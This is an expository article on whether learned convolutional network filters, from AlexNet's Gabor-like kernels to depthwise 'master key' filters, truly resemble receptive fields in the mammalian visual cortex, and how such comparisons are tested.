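# Learned filters in convolutional networks and their resemblance to the visual cortex

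## Filters, receptive fields and the claims that connect them

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that passes an image through a series of layers, the last of which gives an answer such as the name of an object. Each layer applies small arrays of numbers, called filters, to every part of its input. Engineers choose the size and number of filters in each layer, but the numbers in them, called weights, come from training on example images. After training on photographs, the filters of the first layer tend to look like striped patches at various angles and blobs of contrasting colour. Decades earlier, physiologists had described cells that responded most strongly to similar patterns in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes.

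Some researchers take this resemblance as a sign that networks process images in stages, as the brain does. Others take it as a reason to expect that networks contain meaningful parts and that the same parts recur across networks. How far the resemblance supports either view depends on what filters and receptive fields are, and on how much of the resemblance engineers built in.

### How a convolutional network computes

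A grey-scale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A convolutional layer lays a filter over one small patch of the grid, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum, until it has covered the image. Here is a 3 by 3 filter for vertical edges, with two patches it might land on:

```
 filter          edge            flat

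-1  0  1       0 10 10        10 10 10
-1  0  1       0 10 10        10 10 10
-1  0  1       0 10 10        10 10 10
```

On the edge, each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 10) + (1 × 10) = 10, so the three rows total 30. On the flat patch, each row contributes −10 + 0 + 10 = 0. The total is 0 however bright the patch is, because the weights sum to zero. A horizontal edge also gives 0, since the left and right pixels of every row are equal. An edge with the bright side on the left gives −30.

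In general the response at position (x, y) is

r(x, y) = b + Σ w(i, j, c) · I(x + i, y + j, c)

where I is the image, w the filter, b a constant that training also sets, and the sum runs over the filter's positions i and j and over the input's channels c. A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), so a first-layer filter has three sheets of weights. If the sheets are identical, the filter responds to brightness alone. If the red weights are positive where the green ones are negative, red light excites it and green light inhibits it, an arrangement that vision scientists call colour opponency. The sums from one filter form a map the size of the image or a little smaller, and this map is one channel of the layer's output, or one unit.

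The next step is rectification. The usual rule, given in the survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (Hadji and Wildes, 2018), keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The 30 above stays and the −30 becomes zero, so a layer needs two filters to register edges of both polarities.

Pooling then shrinks the map. Max-pooling, a common kind, keeps only the largest value in each small block. In an image where every row is 0 0 0 10 10 10, the filter fits at four positions along the row and gives 0, 30, 30, 0, which pooling in pairs reduces to 30, 30. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the four sums become 30, 30, 0, 0, which pool to 30, 0. The first pooled value is unchanged, and a block spanning all four positions would have given 30 both times. Pooling therefore makes the output less sensitive to small shifts, but it discards information about exact position.

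The pooled maps are the input to the next layer. A second-layer filter has a grid of weights for every first-layer unit, so it can combine a vertical edge with a horizontal one into a response to a corner. It also covers more of the image. With 3 by 3 filters and pooling in 2 by 2 blocks, each second-layer response depends on 8 by 8 pixels. A unit's receptive field is the region that can affect its response at one position, a term that computer vision borrowed from physiology.

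Training starts from random weights and includes no instruction to detect edges. The network labels an image, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the error would change with each weight, and every weight shifts slightly in the direction that reduces it.

### Simple and complex cells

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in V1 of anaesthetised cats while shining spots and bars of light on the retina. *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959; the striate cortex is V1) is based on forty-five cells, each studied for two to nine hours. They moved a small spot of light from place to place and marked a region as excitatory if light there raised the cell's firing, or as inhibitory if light there suppressed firing or set off a burst only when the light went out.

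Physiologists already knew that the output cells of the retina have concentric fields, with a centre and a surround of opposite sign. The cortical fields also had excitatory and inhibitory regions, but these were long and lay side by side. One cell fired strongly to a vertical slit of light 1° wide and 8° long. The same slit turned horizontal had no effect, and neither did a large spot that covered the whole field. The vertical slit lay along the excitatory strip and missed the inhibitory flanks, whereas the other two stimuli fell on both and their effects cancelled, as the positive and negative weights of an edge filter do on a flat patch. Another cell had only two discernible regions, one excitatory and one inhibitory, and responded best when a border between light and dark fell exactly between them.

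In their larger study, *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) classified 233 of 303 cells as simple and 70 as complex. A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. Light adds up within each region, and the two kinds of region oppose each other. A map made with small spots is usually enough to predict, at least qualitatively, how the cell will respond to other shapes. The comparison with filters depends on this last property, because a weighted sum behaves the same way. The count of 233 is uncertain, because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of those cells mainly with moving stimuli and allowed that some might have turned out to be complex on closer study.

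Complex cells also required a stimulus at a particular orientation, and a tilt of 5 to 10 degrees could sharply reduce the response, but the stimulus's position could vary. One cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere within a region about 16° long, which no map of excitatory and inhibitory spots could explain. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* gives a more recent definition based on gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark bands. A simple cell's response depends on where the bands fall (the phase of the grating), while a complex cell responds strongly across a wide range of phases. The two descriptions are not quite equivalent. The cell with the 16° region responded wherever the edge fell within it, but it fired when the light came on if the bright side was on the left, and when the light went off if the bright side was on the right.

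Hubel and Wiesel then proposed how the cortex might build such cells. In their scheme, several cells of the lateral geniculate body, the relay between eye and cortex, have concentric fields whose centres lie along a line, and all of them excite one cortical cell. That cell would have an elongated field, like a simple cell. Several simple cells with the same orientation and staggered positions would in turn excite another cell. An edge anywhere in the area would drive at least one of them, so the cell they feed would behave like a complex cell. The evidence was indirect. Hubel and Wiesel had not traced the connections, but argued from the responses and from their finding that cells with a common orientation sit together in columns, where they could easily connect. They called the schemes tentative and warned readers not to take them literally. They also imagined cells of still higher order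 that would respond to a whole form wherever it appeared.

Beyond V1, researchers associate object recognition with V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which together with V1 make up the ventral stream. Recordings from monkeys in the 1970s revealed cells in IT that responded selectively to triangles, squares or the silhouette of a monkey's hand, largely regardless of position or size. Fukushima (1980) took these recordings as a guide in *Neocognitron*. In general, cells at each successive stage seemed to respond to more complicated features, over larger receptive fields and with more tolerance to shifts.

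### The Gabor function

The usual mathematical description of a simple cell's receptive field is the Gabor function, a sinusoidal grating that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

Positive values represent excitation and negative values inhibition. The angle θ, which gives the direction perpendicular to the stripes, rotates the whole pattern and so sets the preferred orientation. The wavelength λ is the width of one light-dark cycle, and its inverse 1/λ is the preferred spatial frequency, the number of cycles per unit of distance. The envelope has width σ, and for a given wavelength, a larger σ makes more stripes visible. The aspect ratio γ controls the envelope's shape, and values below 1 stretch it along the stripes.

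The phase ψ sets the position of the stripes under the envelope. With ψ = 0, an excitatory strip lies between two inhibitory flanks, so the filter responds well to a bar of light. With ψ = −90°, one side is inhibitory and the other excitatory, which suits an edge. The 3 by 3 filter above is a crude Gabor function of this kind, with θ = 0, a wavelength of four pixels and an envelope wide enough to be nearly flat over three pixels.

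A model of a complex cell squares the responses of two Gabor functions that differ only in phase, by 90°, and adds the squares. As a grating of the matching orientation and frequency drifts across the field, one response rises and falls roughly as a cosine and the other as a sine. Since cos² + sin² = 1, the sum stays nearly constant. Pooling in a convolutional network differs because every value in a pool comes from the same filter. A pooled unit that detects dark-to-light edges will respond to such an edge in several places, but still not to a light-to-dark one.

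### From the cat to the trained network

The modern architecture descends from the cat experiments through the neocognitron, a network designed by Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK. His earlier network had treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns, and he meant the neocognitron to fix this. It alternates layers of S-cells, modelled on simple cells, with layers of C-cells, modelled on complex cells. The S-cells form planes, and all the cells in a plane have the same input weights at different positions, which amounts to applying one filter across the image. A C-cell pools a group of S-cells from one plane and responds whenever at least one of them responds strongly. Fukushima repeated the pair of layers several times, so that the cells in the last layer had receptive fields that covered the whole input.

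The neocognitron learned without labels. Each time it received a pattern, it strengthened the weights of the S-cells with the largest responses in their neighbourhood and made identical changes to the other cells in the same plane. Only the inputs to S-cells could change, while the pooling connections stayed fixed. Fukushima set the S-cells' initial weights to weakly favour a particular orientation, different for each plane. He accepted that the scheme of Hubel and Wiesel "does not hold in its original form", since some complex cells receive direct connections from the geniculate body, but kept it as a description of the main flow of information.

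*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), by Yann LeCun and his colleagues, describes a network that takes a 16 by 16 pixel image of a digit and has ten outputs, one per digit. The network learned all of its connections from its errors through backpropagation, whereas an earlier system had used hand-chosen values in the first few layers. The connections were still "heavily constrained", in that each map came from scanning the image with a single local filter. LeCun and Bengio give a practical reason for this constraint in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*: a detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful everywhere else.

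The breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet, an eight-layer network of the same general kind. It far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. *Brain-inspired algorithms for processing of visual data* (2021) and many other works compare its first-layer filters to Gabor functions.

### What the designers built in

This history limits what we can conclude from the resemblance. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, lists the properties that make these networks attractive as models of the ventral stream: a series of stages, each with maps laid out like the image, and receptive fields that grow with depth. She points out that engineers built in all of these properties. A similarity to the visual system is evidence for a network as a model when nobody engineered that similarity.

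Applied strictly, the rule disqualifies some popular evidence. Deeper units respond to larger regions of the image because the layers are stacked, and they would do so even in a network with random weights. Pooling produces some tolerance to small shifts. A first-layer filter is local because its designer made it, say, 11 pixels wide. None of these facts can count as an independent discovery that networks and brains work alike, because the designers copied these features from a theory about brains, which the physiologists who proposed it considered provisional.

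Nothing in the architecture of LeCun's network or of AlexNet makes a filter striped or gives different filters different orientations. A sceptic could attribute the neocognitron's oriented filters to its starting weights, but these two networks start with random weights, so their oriented filters are a result of learning. Architecture still limits what learning can find. A 3 by 3 filter has room for little more than an edge or a thin bar, so orientation is less surprising in a filter that small than in a large one. Comparisons with an untrained network, which has the same architecture but keeps its random weights, matter so much in this field because they separate what training adds from what the architecture would have supplied anyway.

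Even pairing the first layer with V1 is a choice. In the cat, the signal passes through cells with concentric receptive fields in the retina and the geniculate body before it reaches a simple cell, whereas a standard network goes from pixels to oriented filters in one step. Lindsay suggests that normalising the image and splitting it into colour channels stands in for some of what the retina does. This is reasonable, but the network still has no layer of concentric fields before its oriented filters.

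### Four claims

People who cite the resemblance often make quite different claims. The most modest is that the first-layer filters are selective for orientation, spatial frequency and colour. One can largely check this by looking at the weights, because a first-layer filter is the pattern of excitation and inhibition that a physiologist would have to reconstruct from a cell's responses.

A stronger claim is that the filters match V1 cells in their measured properties. Filters could all be striped and still be a poor copy of the cortex. Among the 116 simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel sorted by layout, 40 had a narrow centre with equal flanks, 38 had a narrow centre with unequal flanks, 21 had a broad centre with concentrated flanks, and 17 had just two regions. A network that learned only the first layout would be selective for orientation but would miss most of this variety. Testing for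 a match requires measuring the same quantities in units and in cells and comparing their distributions.

Both claims apply only to the first layer. To support the idea that successive layers correspond to successive cortical areas, from V1 to V2 to V4 to IT, researchers need to record responses in those areas to the same images the network receives, and show that early layers fit early areas best and late layers fit late ones. Growing receptive fields will produce some of that ordering by themselves, so the test has to show a correspondence that receptive field size doesn't explain.

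The boldest claim is that a network's features are meaningful, that other systems share them, and that the network uses them as the brain uses its own. Any of these three assertions could be true without the others. Ten networks might all learn the same feature, for example, without anyone being able to say what it represents. Showing how a network uses a feature is even harder, because it requires evidence about causes. A network may contain a unit that responds to every dog's face and yet label dogs by the texture of their fur. Researchers have to alter the unit to see whether the label changes, and then ask whether the corresponding change in a brain would have a similar effect.

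## What the first-layer weights look like

A trained network's first-layer filters can be viewed as small colour pictures, because each filter's three sheets of weights correspond to the red, green and blue values of a photograph. When the weights are shifted and scaled to fit a screen's range, the three weights at each position become one coloured dot, with mid-grey for zero. Filters that respond only to brightness appear in greys, and colour-opponent filters appear in colour.

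A picture of a filter's weights is a map of excitation and inhibition. It also shows which patch excites the filter most among patches of equal contrast, because the response is largest when the pixel values are proportional to the weights. Patches have equal contrast when the squares of their pixel values, measured from the average, add up to the same total.

Neither reading works for the second layer. In AlexNet, a second-layer filter has 48 channels, each containing weights on the responses of one first-layer filter. Each channel can be printed as a grey image, but a bright pixel would represent a positive weight on whatever that first-layer filter detects, and a screen with three primary colours can't combine 48 channels into one colour image. Multiplying the weights of the two layers together doesn't give a single pattern over pixels either, because rectification and pooling come between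 them.

### AlexNet's 96 filters

The best-known pictures of first-layer weights come from AlexNet. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) gave the network 96 first-layer filters, each 11 × 11 pixels with three channels. Each filter has 363 weights, for a total of 34,848, less than a thousandth of the network's 60 million. The filters moved across the image four pixels at a time (a stride of 4), so neighbouring windows overlapped by seven pixels.

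All the weights started as small random numbers. The network received the photographs as raw red, green and blue values, with only the average over the training set subtracted, so no earlier processing had picked out the edges. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs. After training, the first layer contained "a variety of frequency- and orientation-selective kernels, as well as various colored blobs" (kernel is another word for filter). Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 filters but did not count the striped ones or measure any filter's preferred angle.

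Krizhevsky and colleagues split their network across two graphics processors (GPUs) because it was too big for the memory of one, putting half of each layer's filters on each. Both halves of the first layer received the same image, but the GPUs exchanged nothing until the third layer, so each second-layer filter could take input only from the 48 first-layer filters on its own GPU. After training, the first-layer filters on one GPU were largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other were largely colour-specific. They reported that this happened in every run, whatever the starting weights, although the two GPUs could swap roles.

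*Branch Specialization*, an article in the journal Distill, describes the two groups as black-and-white Gabor filters and colour detectors of low spatial frequency. It calls AlexNet the earliest known example of such a division of labour between branches of a network. By the time of *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022), researchers had seen similar divisions in other architectures and tasks.

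The colour split is stronger evidence about learning than the stripes alone, because each half had 48 filters and the same input, and nothing in the design assigned colour to either. Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute the split to the restricted connections between the halves. This seems right, since a second-layer filter can combine only the outputs of first-layer filters in its own half. But they do not report how many runs they made, and all the runs they describe used the same kind of network. The result therefore shows that training is repeatable, but not that different systems learn the same features.

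The AlexNet paper mentions biology in only two places, neither of which concerns the filters, and it never mentions V1 or Gabor functions. After the first and second layers, the network divides each response by a quantity that grows with the responses of neighbouring maps at the same position. Krizhevsky and colleagues call this a form of lateral inhibition, the process by which active neurons suppress their neighbours. The likeness is loose, because the maps are neighbours only in an arbitrary numbering. Near the end, they also remark that networks would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to match the infero-temporal pathway of the human visual system.

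### Where the comparison with V1 came from

Vision scientists made this comparison in the 1990s, before AlexNet, for filters learned by sparse coding, a method that describes each image patch with as few active elements as possible. It is harder to establish who first made it for convolutional networks trained on photographs. *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) credits the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, published in 2016, four years after AlexNet, but there may well be an earlier source.

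Later writers have tended to attribute the comparison to the original paper. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) cites the AlexNet paper for first-layer filters that resemble Gabor functions or colour blobs, although Krizhevsky and colleagues had written only of selectivity for frequency and orientation. A plain edge detector, for example, is selective for orientation but is not a Gabor function. Calling a filter a Gabor function implies that a particular formula fits its weights, and calling it V1-like makes a further claim about cells. Looking at the 96 pictures is not enough to establish either claim.

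### Filter size and visible stripes

How much a picture can show depends on how many pixels it has. To display a Gabor function, a filter must be wide enough for both the stripes and their fading. Here is one row of a Gabor function with a wavelength of four pixels and an envelope width σ of two pixels, first in an 11-pixel window and then in a 3-pixel one:

```
11 pixels:  0  .14  0  -.61  0  1  0  -.61  0  .14  0
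 3 pixels:                   0  1  0
```

The wider window has room for a central excitatory strip, two inhibitory flanks and a faint outer pair of excitatory strips. The narrow one keeps only the central strip, which could just as easily belong to a detector of thin lines. A 3 by 3 filter can include flanks if the stripes are as fine as the pixel grid allows (−1, 2, −1, for instance), but that leaves no pixels for the stripes to fade across. If the wavelength is longer than three pixels, the filter can't fit a full cycle. The small grid also limits orientation, because a line through its center can run cleanly in only four directions.

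Zeiler and Fergus soon redesigned AlexNet's first layer with 7 by 7 filters, and other designers went down to 3 by 3. A network with such small filters may still respond selectively to stripes. Two consecutive 3 by 3 layers cover 5 by 5 pixels and three cover 7 by 7, so a deeper unit could acquire a Gabor-like preference that isn't visible in any single filter. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* lists similar units, "complex Gabor" detectors that resemble complex cells, in a Google network whose first-layer filters are larger. The absence of visible stripes in a small filter is therefore poor evidence that a network handles orientation differently.

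Small filters are plentiful enough to compare statistically. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected over 1.4 billion 3 by 3 filters from hundreds of trained networks and compared their distributions across data sets, architectures and tasks. The filters were fairly similar across most of these groups, and the most specialised ones were in the last layers. This somewhat supports the idea that networks converge on the same filters, but it is weaker evidence than the number of filters suggests, because a filter with only nine weights can take few distinct shapes.

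Vision transformers, which have competed with convolutional networks since about 2020, cut the image into square patches that do not overlap and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels. This is a convolution whose stride equals the width of its filters, and its weights can be shown as colour pictures, as AlexNet's can. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a common choice, each filter has 768 weights, more than twice as many as in AlexNet.

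There is little evidence about what these filters look like. Babaiee and colleagues remark that patching layers learn Gabor-like filters, but they were writing about convolutional networks that borrowed the layer from transformers, and they left it out of their analysis. One of those networks, ConvNeXt V2, uses patches of only 4 by 4 pixels. A patch that small can hold two cycles of the finest possible stripes but not a fading envelope, so "Gabor-like" can mean little more than "striped" there. The transformer's own 16 by 16 filters are large enough for an envelope, but Babaiee and colleagues report no measurements of them with their remark.

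### Depthwise filters in the deeper layers

Some recent convolutional networks have filters that can be printed as images at any depth. An ordinary layer gives each unit one sheet of weights per input channel, but a depthwise-separable layer works in two steps. The depthwise step applies a single filter to each input channel and keeps the responses separate. The pointwise step forms weighted sums across channels at each position, without using neighbouring positions. With 96 channels in and out and 7 by 7 filters, an ordinary layer needs 49 × 96 × 96 = 451,584 weights, while the separable version needs 49 × 96 + 96 × 96 = 13,920.

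Designers adopted depthwise convolution because it saves computation, but it also makes the weights easier to inspect, since each depthwise filter is a single two-dimensional grid that can be shown as one greyscale image. Babaiee and colleagues saw no structure in filters sampled at random from all layers of ordinary networks such as VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. They did see clear, recurring patterns in depthwise filters from other networks, even in the last layers.

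To sort the patterns, the researchers collected more than a million filters in each of two sizes, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7, from networks trained on ImageNet. They subtracted each filter's average and scaled the result to a standard length, so that only the filter's shape remained. Then they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and is trained to reconstruct it. The middle layer held a single number between 0 and 1. Running evenly spaced numbers through the second half of the autoencoder produced a spectrum of typical filters, which the researchers divided by eye into ten labelled clusters.

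Most of the clusters resemble a difference of Gaussians (DoG) or one of its derivatives. With g(x, y; σ) for a bell-shaped Gaussian of width σ, the difference is

DoG(x, y) = g(x, y; σ₁) − g(x, y; σ₂), with σ₁ < σ₂

Subtracting a broad Gaussian from a narrow one gives a filter with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, because the narrow Gaussian is higher in the middle and the broad one reaches further out. Reversing the signs gives an inhibitory centre. The first derivative of a Gaussian along one axis has a positive region beside a negative one, so it acts as an edge detector. The second derivative has a central strip with flanks of the opposite sign.

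The share of 7 by 7 filters that matched some point on the spectrum varied with the architecture. It was 95.2 per cent in ConvNeXt Tiny and 97.3 per cent in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, but 80.7 per cent in HorNet Tiny, 78.9 per cent in MogaNet Small and 56.6 per cent in ConvMixer. The share also varied with model size and training data. It was lower in the largest ConvNeXtV2 than in the Tiny version, at 82.1 per cent when the model was trained on the usual thousand ImageNet categories and 92.4 per cent when it was trained on the larger collection of about 22,000.

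The share of filters that match a DoG or a derivative is lower than these percentages, which include all ten clusters. Two of the ten are crosses, for which Babaiee and colleagues could not find an exact formula. In ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, crosses become more common with depth and make up almost all of the common patterns in the final layer, so the difference is large in the deepest layers.

The test for a match was also lenient. A 7 by 7 filter counted as a match if its cosine dissimilarity to the nearest typical filter was below 0.3. If dissimilarity means one minus the cosine, as it usually does, a correlation of just over 0.7 was enough, and at that level the typical shape accounts for only about half of the variation in the filter's weights. Random noise would almost never pass, so the patterns are real, but a classified filter may only roughly resemble the typical one.

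The patterns also varied with filter size. Many networks with 5 by 5 filters had one or two layers full of solid squares in a corner. Babaiee and colleagues trained one of these networks, EfficientNet-B4, twice more from different random weights and saw a similar trend both times, so the starting weights are probably not the cause. The autoencoder fitted 3 by 3 filters badly, but a simpler clustering method again found spots and edge-like patterns in MobileNetV3.

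Babaiee and colleagues see a profound link with the visual systems of mammals, which neuroscientists have long described with the same formulas. The most frequent patterns have a centre and a surround and no preferred orientation, like the concentric fields of the retina and the geniculate body. Only the rarer derivatives resemble the fields of simple cells, so the correspondence differs from the one people usually have in mind with AlexNet. The order is also the reverse of the cat's, because the depthwise layers follow a patching layer that, by Babaiee and colleagues' account, has already learned Gabor-like filters.

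The comparison also means something different in deeper layers. A first-layer filter acts on brightness and colour, as a receptive field does. A depthwise filter in the tenth layer acts on a feature map that the previous nine layers have computed. If that map marks where there is fur, a centre-surround filter responds to an isolated spot of fur, which no cell in the retina does.

### Eight filters in place of thousands

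If a network's filters come in so few shapes, it might manage with far fewer of them. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (depthwise-separable networks). They took 50 typical filters from an autoencoder's spectrum and replaced every depthwise filter in a trained network with its closest match, scaled and with a constant added. Then they removed candidates one at a time from ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, always dropping the one whose removal did the least damage. Accuracy held up until about ten remained and then fell steeply. A second search near those ten ended with eight.

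The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images that each network labelled correctly after the replacement, with no further training.

| Network | Trained filters | Original | 50 candidates | 10 candidates, evenly spaced | 8 chosen | 8 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0 | 75.4 | 1.0 | 76.7 | 0.10 |
| ConvNeXtV2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 2.0 | 82.8 | 0.09 |
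| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 66.3 | 76.0 | 0.96 |

Random filters reduce the two ConvNeXtV2 networks to chance accuracy, which is 0.1 per cent for a thousand categories, and HorNet almost to chance. The eight chosen shapes preserve most of the accuracy, even in HorNet, which was not used in the search. A trained network evidently depends on the approximate shapes of its filters, but the details also matter, since ConvNeXtV2 Tiny loses more than six points.

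In a second experiment, Babaiee and colleagues froze the eight filters in place before training. Training could still adjust a constant added to each filter, along with the rest of the network. ConvNeXtV2 Tiny reached 82.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.5 per cent under ordinary training, and HorNet Tiny reached 81.8 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent. On two small photo datasets, one of flowers and one of pets, the frozen filters did much better than filters learned from scratch, presumably because a few thousand images are too few to learn good filters.

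A network of this kind clearly doesn't need thousands of individually learned shapes, but it is unclear whether it needs these eight in particular. The control with random filters used only networks that had already trained with other filters, and any unfamiliar filters would harm those networks. To find out how special the eight are, someone would have to train a network from the beginning with eight frozen random filters, and Babaiee and colleagues do not report doing this.

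Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, asked how well formulas describe the eight filters. Four are roughly differences between adjacent pixels, one each for up, down, left and right. Two are smoother first derivatives of a Gaussian, one horizontal and one vertical. One is a centre with a weak surround, and the last is a Gaussian blur.

The match with the smoother derivatives can be checked numerically. In the horizontal derivative of a Gaussian, the absolute values of the weights have a variance of 2σ² horizontally and σ² vertically, a ratio of 2 whatever the width. Lindeberg and colleagues measured variances of 3.85 and 1.85 for one learned filter and 3.35 and 1.63 for the other, so both ratios are about 2.1. When they put idealised versions of all eight filters into a reduced ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the network did almost as well on ImageNet as with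 learned filters. Two of the three researchers had also extracted the eight filters, so this is a careful description rather than an independent replication.

Their measurements also reveal a difference from the cortex. All eight filters line up with the horizontal and vertical axes of the pixel grid or have no direction at all, whereas simple cells prefer many different angles. The network may not be missing anything as a result. For a Gaussian g, the derivative in the direction θ is

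cos θ · (horizontal derivative) + sin θ · (vertical derivative)

so a later step that receives both derivatives of the same map can respond to an edge at any angle by weighting them appropriately. Such a network could be selective for slanted edges without having a single slanted filter to print.

### What the pictures leave out

A picture of a filter doesn't show what the network uses it for, as an experiment in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* demonstrates. Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvNeXt Tiny on the ImageNet categories for man-made things, copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them and trained everything else on the categories for natural things. The new network reached 86.9 per cent accuracy, the same as one that had learned its own filters. When they randomly shuffled the copied filters across the layers before training, so that filters from the end of the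 network could be placed near the beginning, accuracy was still 86.2 per cent. A filter's shape evidently doesn't determine its function, since the pointwise weights can learn to use it in almost any layer.

The shuffle left out the patching layer's filters, so it does not prove the same for a first layer. But the weights of later layers also determine the effect of each first-layer response. If every second-layer weight on a striped filter's map were close to zero, the filter would look the same in a picture but have almost no influence on the network's answer. Stretching each filter to the full range of the screen can also make a filter with tiny weights look as bold as one with large weights. Only removing or replacing AlexNet's striped filters could show whether the network depends on them.

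Pictures of the filters also do not establish how closely they match V1. Even size is hard to compare, because physiologists measure receptive fields in degrees of visual angle and engineers measure filters in pixels. An 11-pixel AlexNet filter would span about half a degree if the 224-pixel image filled 10 degrees of a cat's view, and about one degree if it filled 20. The number of stripes, the elongation of the envelope and the spread of preferred angles do not depend on the image's assumed visual angle, so they are fairer to compare.

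## Comparing first-layer units with V1 cells

Researchers compare the stripes and envelopes of filters and cells by fitting a Gabor function to each one and examining the distributions of the fitted values.

### Fitting a Gabor function

The fit has eight adjustable numbers: the Gabor function's height, the two coordinates of its centre, the angle of the stripes, the width and length of the envelope, and the frequency and phase of the grating. A computer starts from a guess, subtracts the resulting function from the filter's weights, squares the differences and adds them up. It then adjusts the eight numbers until the total stops falling.

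An 11 by 11 filter has 121 weights per input channel, so a function with eight parameters can fit one channel closely only if the weights have that function's shape. Almost any pattern in a 3 by 3 filter would give a good fit, because each channel has only nine weights, so the comparisons below all use larger filters.

Some filters fit badly whatever the eight numbers are, and researchers usually drop them. This is sensible, because "frequency" is meaningless for a pattern that isn't a grating, but it also removes the filters that least resemble V1 cells. In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) kept the 48 best-fitting filters out of 64 and reported a mean correlation of 93 per cent between these filters and their fits, an average that leaves out the worst-fitting quarter of the layer. Some filters in that layer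 had more complex shapes that were neither blobs nor Gabor functions.

### The shapes of macaque receptive fields

In *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, Ringach (2002) mapped the receptive fields of simple cells in macaque V1, and his measurements have become a benchmark for networks. He showed anaesthetised monkeys a random sequence of gratings and measured how often each grating preceded a cell's spikes. Adding up the gratings, each weighted by this frequency, gives a map of the cell's receptive field.

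The method only works if the eyes stay still. For a cell that prefers 4 cycles per degree, an eye drift of a thirtieth of a degree shifts the apparent phase by 48°. Ringach discarded 37 of 107 measurements because the eyes seemed to have moved or the two halves of the data disagreed, which left 70.

Two numbers from each fit describe the shape of a receptive field:

n_x = σ_x · f and n_y = σ_y · f

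Here f is the frequency of the grating, σ_x is the width of the envelope across the stripes and σ_y is its length along them. Multiplying by f expresses both in periods of the grating, so pixels and degrees cancel out. The 11-pixel Gabor function from the discussion of filter size has a wavelength of four pixels and an envelope width of two. If its envelope is twice as long as it is wide, then n_x = 2 × ¼ = 0.5 and n_y = 4 × ¼ = 1. A monkey V1 cell that responds best to 4 cycles per degree has the same two numbers if its envelope is 0.125° wide and 0.25° long. Moving, rotating or evenly enlarging the receptive field, or shifting its phase, changes neither number.

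Small values correspond to weak stripes and poor tuning. The table shows this for three Gabor functions with an excitatory strip in the middle. The percentages follow from the formula.

| n_x, n_y | Strength of flanks, relative to centre | Response to uniform light, relative to preferred grating | Response when that grating turns by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 13% | 87% | 40% |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 33% | 34% | 6% |
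| 0.5, 1.0 | 63% | 1% | 0% |

The first of these is little more than a blob. It responds almost as strongly to even illumination as to a grating, and its response does not change much with the grating's angle.

Ringach's cells lay roughly along a single curve in the plane of n_x and n_y, from blobs near the origin to elongated fields with several stripes further out. The median distance from the origin was 0.43, close to the table's second row, while the boldly striped third row is at 1.12. A first layer with only crisp, many-striped filters might look like a diagram of V1, but it would therefore be a poor match for the monkey's cells.

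The phases were also unevenly spread. Ringach counted mirror images and sign reversals as the same shape, so phase ranged from even symmetry (a central strip with matching flanks) to odd symmetry (an excitatory side and an inhibitory side). The cells clustered at the two ends, and the well-tuned ones tended to be odd. Earlier studies of cats had found no such clusters. Ringach thought noisier measurements might explain this, but he did not rule out a real difference between the species.

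He also tried the test on filters derived from two theories of how a brain might encode natural images efficiently. Both sets fitted Gabor functions reasonably well, but the filters had too many stripes and hardly any were blobs. A set of filters can therefore fit Gabor functions well individually without having the mix of shapes found in V1.

### Trained networks on the same plot

Bertoni, Citti and Sarti (2019), in *LGN-CNN*, added a layer before the oriented filters in a small network. AlexNet has no such layer. LGN stands for lateral geniculate nucleus, another name for the lateral geniculate body. The whole image must pass through the added layer's single 7 by 7 filter, so a strong preference for one orientation would weaken edges at other angles. After training on greyscale photographs, the filter had a centre and an opposing surround. Its correlation with the Laplacian of a Gaussian,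 a standard formula for the receptive fields of geniculate cells, was 95 per cent.

The training set included rotated copies of each photograph, which might have made the filter more symmetrical, but the correlation was still 94 per cent without them. When the layer had two filters, one developed an excitatory centre and the other an inhibitory centre. The geniculate body contains cells of both kinds.

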